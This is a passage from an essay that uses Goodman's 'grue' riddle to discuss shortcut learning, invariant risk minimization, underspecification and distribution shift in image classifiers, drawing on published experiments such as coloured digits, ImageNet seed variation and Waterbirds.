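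A learner that maximises training accuracy should classify by colour, which gives the right label for 85 per cent of the pooled training images. It should do so even when colour and shape disagree, because the odds in favour of colour are almost 6 to 1 and those in favour of shape are only 3 to 1. On the test set, the same rule misclassifies 90 per cent of the images.

| Training method | Accuracy on training sets | Accuracy on test set |
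|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Arjovsky and colleagues' method | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule using only shape | 75% | 75% |

The ordinary network met its training objective. The emeralds examined before *t* support "green" and "grue" equally, but here the pooled training data favoured the rule that later failed.

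### Relations that hold in every training set

The link between colour and label varies between the two training sets, so a cautious learner might expect it to vary again, but pooling the data hides this variation. In one set, 80 per cent of the red images have the label that goes with red, and in the other, 90 per cent do. In both sets, 75 per cent of the images of digits 5 to 9 have the label that goes with those digits.

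Researchers routinely discard this kind of information by shuffling their data, which Arjovsky and colleagues point out is "not something that Nature does for us". They propose keeping data from different places, times or instruments apart, as separate *environments*. The learner then looks for a representation Φ (phi) of the image such that

E[*Y* | Φ(*X*) = *h*] is the same in every training environment

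for every value *h* that the environments share. In words, a given value of the representation should support the same prediction about the label *Y* everywhere.

This condition is hard to impose exactly, so the practical version adds a penalty to the usual loss. It minimises

Σ [*R*ₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of *R*ₑ(*w*Φ) at *w* = 1)²]

where the sum runs over the environments, Φ is now the network's score, *R*ₑ is the average loss in environment *e*, and λ (lambda) sets the weight of the penalty. The number *w* multiplies every score, so raising it makes the network more confident. If a network goes by colour, more confidence would reduce its loss where colour is right 90 per cent of the time, and less confidence would reduce it where colour is right 80 per cent of the time. No single level suits both, so the network pays a penalty. A network that goes by shape can have the right level of confidence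 in both environments.

Arjovsky and colleagues compare this with physics, where the same law describes a falling apple and the planets. Stability across environments gives a reason to prefer shape, and that reason doesn't depend on anyone's record of past predictions. But stability can't separate "green" from "grue". In every mine dug before *t*, all the emeralds were both green and grue, so being an emerald was as stably related to being grue as to being green.

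The result also depends on how the researcher divides the data. Suppose the researcher pools the two training sets and sorts the images into two new groups of equal size. Shape predicts the label 90 per cent of the time in one group and 60 per cent in the other, while colour predicts it 85 per cent of the time in both, so the same principle now favours colour. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting data by arbitrary variables can destroy the relation of interest in this way. The researcher judges that a division by country or year is natural and that this one is contrived, much as the speaker chose between "green" and "grue" as a basic word.

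### When the method fails

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the coloured digits to two inputs, one for shape and one for colour. In one version, shape predicts the label 90 per cent of the time in every environment, while colour predicts it 80 and 75 per cent of the time in the two training environments and 10 per cent in the test environment. A rule that satisfies the exact condition has an average squared loss of 0.18 in the test environment. Ordinary training gives about 0.3 and the practical method 0.38, so the classifier trained to ignore colour relied on it more than the ordinarily trained one did.

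The practical method fails because its penalty checks only whether multiplying all the scores by the same number would help. A network can be overconfident on some images and underconfident on others, and the two errors cancel out. Adding any number of training sets in which colour predicted the label more than 72 per cent of the time would not have solved this.

The original success also depended partly on using the test set to choose the method's settings. Arjovsky and colleagues tried many random settings and kept those with the best worst-case accuracy across the training and test environments, which is like choosing a hypothesis after looking at some emeralds from after *t*. When Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods over random settings, the new method still clearly had a lower test loss on the original task. But someone who chose a network by its training results would have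 picked one that did notably worse on the test set than a rule that always gives a score of zero.

In another construction by Kamath and colleagues, the environments vary continuously with a parameter θ (theta) between 0 and 1. A relation can hold in every environment with θ below a quarter and still break down at higher values, so even infinitely many training environments from that range would not reveal the problem. The relation behaves like grue, with θ in place of the date. They also proved a more hopeful result. If the probabilities vary *analytically*, which means so smoothly that any short stretch determines all the rest, two environments are almost always enough for the exact method. That assumption rules out a grue-like change, but someone who has seen only low values of θ cannot check it. They write that the right notion of invariance "really depends on what we know about the set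 ...".

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed that in a linear model invariant risk minimization finds the stable features only if the training environments outnumber the features that vary between environments. Photographs may have very many of these varying features. In the non-linear case, they proved that some predictor almost matches the ideal one in training, yet behaves like an ordinarily trained network on nearly all images from a sufficiently different environment. This grue-like predictor can satisfy the method's criterion almost perfectly, but they did not prove that training would find it.

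Results on less artificial data have been disappointing. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared methods designed for new environments under equal conditions, and none beat ordinary training by a significant margin. On the benchmark's version of the coloured digits, *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reports 52.0 per cent for the invariant method and 51.5 per cent for ordinary training. Recent results are similar. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 81.1 per cent for the invariant method and 83.8 per cent for ordinary training on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), both scored 62.2 per cent, and the paper's own method scored about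 two points higher.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that such methods clearly helped only when the misleading correlation was extreme, and even then performance stayed poor. The coloured digits have an extreme correlation of this kind, so they probably make these methods look more useful than they usually are.

### Networks with equal scores

The hypotheses in Goodman's riddle fit the evidence equally well, unlike the two rules for the coloured digits. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied the closest practical counterpart to the riddle in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source.

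Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic in a population of *N* people. If *I* people are infected and *S* are still susceptible, the number infected changes at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = β*IS*/*N* − *I*/*D*

where β (beta) measures how fast the disease spreads and *D* is how long a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so *S*/*N* is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*. Early case counts reveal this difference but not the two numbers behind it.

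Suppose one forecaster assumes that β is 0.25 a day and *D* is 20 days, while another assumes 0.7 a day and 2 days. Infections at first grow by about 22 per cent a day in both models, but at the peak 48 per cent of the population is infected at once in the first model and less than 5 per cent in the second. The two forecasts agree on the early data and later diverge, as "green" and "grue" do, but neither contains an arbitrary exception. Doctors can also help decide between them immediately by measuring how long patients stay infectious.

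D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines, for example, the starting weights. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already been trained on a much bigger collection and needed only a final stage of training. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

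| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual settings and positions) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The scores of the fifty ResNet-50s varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If their scores on pixelated images follow a bell curve, the best and worst would typically be about 11 percentage points apart. Nothing in the training data favoured one of these networks over another, so the random seed determined which one training produced. The effect was much smaller for some other changes, such as brightness.

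In a similar test, ten networks that detected diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on photographs from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. Two of the networks estimated risk about equally well for all four familiar camera types but differed clearly on the fifth.

The match with Goodman's riddle is still imperfect, because networks with equal scores can give different answers. On average, two of the ResNet-50s gave different labels to 16 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs, whereas "green" and "grue" both apply to every emerald examined before *t*. A researcher could therefore have noticed before the shift that these networks had learned different rules, but could not have told which would classify pixelated images more accurately.

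D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from *structural* failure, in which relying on the wrong feature improves training accuracy, as with the coloured digits. A learner has to give up some of that accuracy to avoid using colour. If many rules score equally well, a learner could choose a better one without losing accuracy, provided that it had some further reason for the choice.

### Accuracy before and after a shift

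If networks mainly learned shortcuts, those with the best scores on familiar data would often do worst after a shift. If a series of networks classified the coloured digits by colour on a growing share of images and by shape on the rest, each percentage point gained in training accuracy would come with a 6.5-point drop in test accuracy.

By contrast, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, studied more than 3,000 trained models and found that those that did better on familiar data usually did better on shifted data too. The relation was often very precise. On CIFAR-10, differences in ordinary accuracy accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in accuracy on foggy images, after the researchers stretched the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. The figure was 98 per cent for later satellite images. At new camera-trap sites, it was 88 per cent for models first trained on ImageNet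 but only 54 per cent for models trained from scratch.

The trend suggests that whatever raises accuracy on familiar pictures usually helps on shifted ones too, which is some evidence that what better networks learn is projectible. It does not mean that the models are robust, since almost all of them lose accuracy after such shifts. The trend is compatible with the results on random seeds, because networks trained in the same way differ too little in accuracy on familiar pictures for the trend to predict which will do better on shifted ones.

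Miller and colleagues themselves reported exceptions. One was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images used to test whether a classifier can detect tumours in images from a hospital that supplied no training images. Among models with 95 per cent accuracy on the training hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real datasets on which models that were more accurate before a shift tended to be less accurate after it. They added that researchers who keep only the models that score best before the shift will necessarily miss such cases.

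Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks do not test for shortcuts. A test can reveal reliance on a shortcut only if the shortcut's link with the label changes enough to hurt accuracy, and under the conditions they derive, the strong upward trend should then disappear. Most of the leading benchmarks show the trend. If their argument is right, the trend is poor evidence that shortcuts are rare. But benchmarks chosen because they lack the trend would be equally poor evidence that shortcuts are common, since choosing them this way selects for shifts that hurt accuracy.

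An average can also hide a decline. Suppose one model scores 80 per cent on three quarters of the shifted images and 60 per cent on the rest, while a model with higher ordinary accuracy scores 78 and 80 per cent. The average rises from 75 to 78.5 per cent, even though the second model does worse on three quarters of the images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for large groups of images on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse.

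In a collection of 71,433 chest X-rays, accuracy before and after the shift had a correlation of 0.86 across all the images, but for a group of 55,000 X-rays, 77 per cent of the total, the correlation was −0.60. In other collections, the groups with a negative correlation were much smaller, at 25 per cent of one set of camera-trap pictures and 6 per cent of the PACS sketches.

A search through so many possible groups might find a negative correlation by luck. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the images with one set of models and measuring the correlation with others. Random groups kept the positive trend, and the images that models most often got wrong showed only a weak one. The finding is therefore unlikely to be luck, but a correlation does not show how much accuracy the better models lost. The researchers also picked the X-rays based on the models' answers, so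 the group does not correspond to a hospital where anyone would use the models.

A method that improves performance under one kind of shift can make it worse under another. In Yin and colleagues' tests, adversarial training lowered accuracy on foggy, low-contrast images by about 30 percentage points. Even training on a similar disturbance can fail to help. When the researchers trained a network on random noise with the same mix of spatial frequencies as fog, it became worse at recognising objects in fog.

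### Failure shows a limited range

A feature's failure under a shift does not show that the feature was never real. If it did, "green" would not be real either, because a green leaf looks almost black under a red lamp. People who sort leaves by their apparent colour will make mistakes under that lamp, but they conclude that the method has limits and look again in daylight.

The lamp and the coloured digits illustrate different limits. Under the lamp, the leaf is still green but the observer cannot see that it is. In the digits' test set, the network can detect the colour, but the colour's connection with the label has changed. Animals on unusual backgrounds are closer to the digits. Better lighting or a better camera might solve the problem with the leaf but would not help with the digits.

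Researchers often call a correlation that changes in this way "spurious", which encourages the inference. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the word because a label can cause a feature whose strength varies between environments. The coloured digits are an example, since the computer chose each colour based on the label. The assumption that the colouring rule would stay the same failed, but the correlation in the training sets was neither a coincidence nor a mistake by the network.

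A limited range can still be a serious defect. If a feature works at only one hospital, nobody should use it at another, even if its connection with the disease is real at the first. In practice, users need to know whether new cases lie within the feature's range, and a single failure does not settle that.

### Success leaves other rules open

Surviving several shifts does not show that a feature is safe to project. Each successful test rules out only some of the competing rules. A network that recognises cows on beaches and in snow is not using the rule "large animal on grass", but many other rules give the same answers on grass, on beaches and in snow, and different answers elsewhere.

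This is Goodman's problem again, applied to shifts instead of emeralds, because the tester has to ask which shifts represent future changes. Networks that coped with random noise did badly in fog, so "survives changes to the image" is too broad a description to project from noise to fog. Arjovsky and colleagues aim for good performance in all environments, including hypothetical ones such as a world with the Sun switched off, and no finite list of tests could cover them all.

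Removing a known shortcut does not ensure that a classifier stops relying on shortcuts. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) points out that Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, tests for only one shortcut, whereas real images contain several. A network that learns to ignore the background may depend more on another cue, such as an object that often appears nearby.

Knowledge about the subject helps a tester choose which distribution shifts to test. Hospitals replace their scanners, animals wander and photographers work in bad weather, so a tester has good reason to include these changes before stranger ones. But such reasons also rest on past experience of what tends to change, and the tester has to project that experience too. Passed tests can still support a prediction, but only together with a view about how future conditions will resemble the tested ones.

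### A wrong label can be a right answer about something else

It takes a further inference to get from a wrong label to a false prediction. On the test set of coloured digits, a network that relies on colour gets 90 per cent of the labels wrong, yet it may sort red from green without error. A network that read every digit perfectly would also be marked wrong on about a quarter of the images, because the researchers reversed the labels on those images. In both cases, the score measures agreement with labels that somebody chose.

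How much this matters depends on where the labels come from. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue in which a fictional student argues that most image classifiers predict human annotations. On that view, the network's task is to imitate the people who labelled the pictures, and a failure shows that it departs from their practice. Other labels record something the annotators did not decide. If the label for an X-ray comes from a later biopsy, a wrong answer is a false statement about the patient, even if the network has correctly identified the hospital.

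The defence that a network tracks a different property is easy to overuse, because someone can invent a property to fit any set of answers, however erratic, as Goodman invented "grue". The defence is informative only if someone can state the property in advance and check it on new images. The colour of the digits easily meets this condition. Nobody has yet tested most of the fine patterns behind adversarial examples in this way, because nobody can say what the property would be.

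### How shortcuts differ from grue

A shortcut, like grue, agrees with a better rule on the cases seen so far. But "grue" looks more complicated than "green" to nearly everyone, whereas a shortcut is often simpler than the intended rule. To tell red digits from green ones, a network need only compare the total red and green in the image, but to tell a 4 from a 9, it must detect how the strokes join. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) notes that researchers generally treat the intended features as harder to learn.

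The usual response to Goodman in machine learning, a preference for simple hypotheses, can therefore make shortcuts more likely. Deng and Varzi mention a classifier that seemed to identify criminals from portraits with high accuracy. Critics found that it was mainly detecting whether the person frowned. A preference for simplicity would help a learner reject "grue", but it wouldn't stop the learner from relying on frowns. But not every shortcut is simple. The traces a hospital leaves on an X-ray may be spread across the whole image, and it isn't obvious that they are easier to describe than cloudy lungs.

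The other difference is that evidence available now, such as a photograph of a cow on a beach, can expose a shortcut. Sometimes the evidence is already in the training set. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) searched Waterbirds for pictures that break the shortcut, using no information about the backgrounds. A network that has fitted these exceptions individually gives answers to them that change more easily, so Kumar applied the same disturbance to every training picture and noted which answers changed.

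Giving the suspected exceptions more weight in a second round of training raised accuracy on the worst pairing of bird and background from 57.3 to 80.8 per cent. With full information about the backgrounds, accuracy reached 85.8 per cent. So most of the improvement did not require knowing the shortcut in advance.

Such methods need exceptions to work with, and a handful may not be enough. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that the final accuracy of corrected models was much lower than their accuracy on the data used to choose between them. When that data contains only two examples of a rare group, a model can get both right by luck. For subtle shortcuts, the study's selection procedure sometimes picked a model that did worse on new images than one it had rejected.
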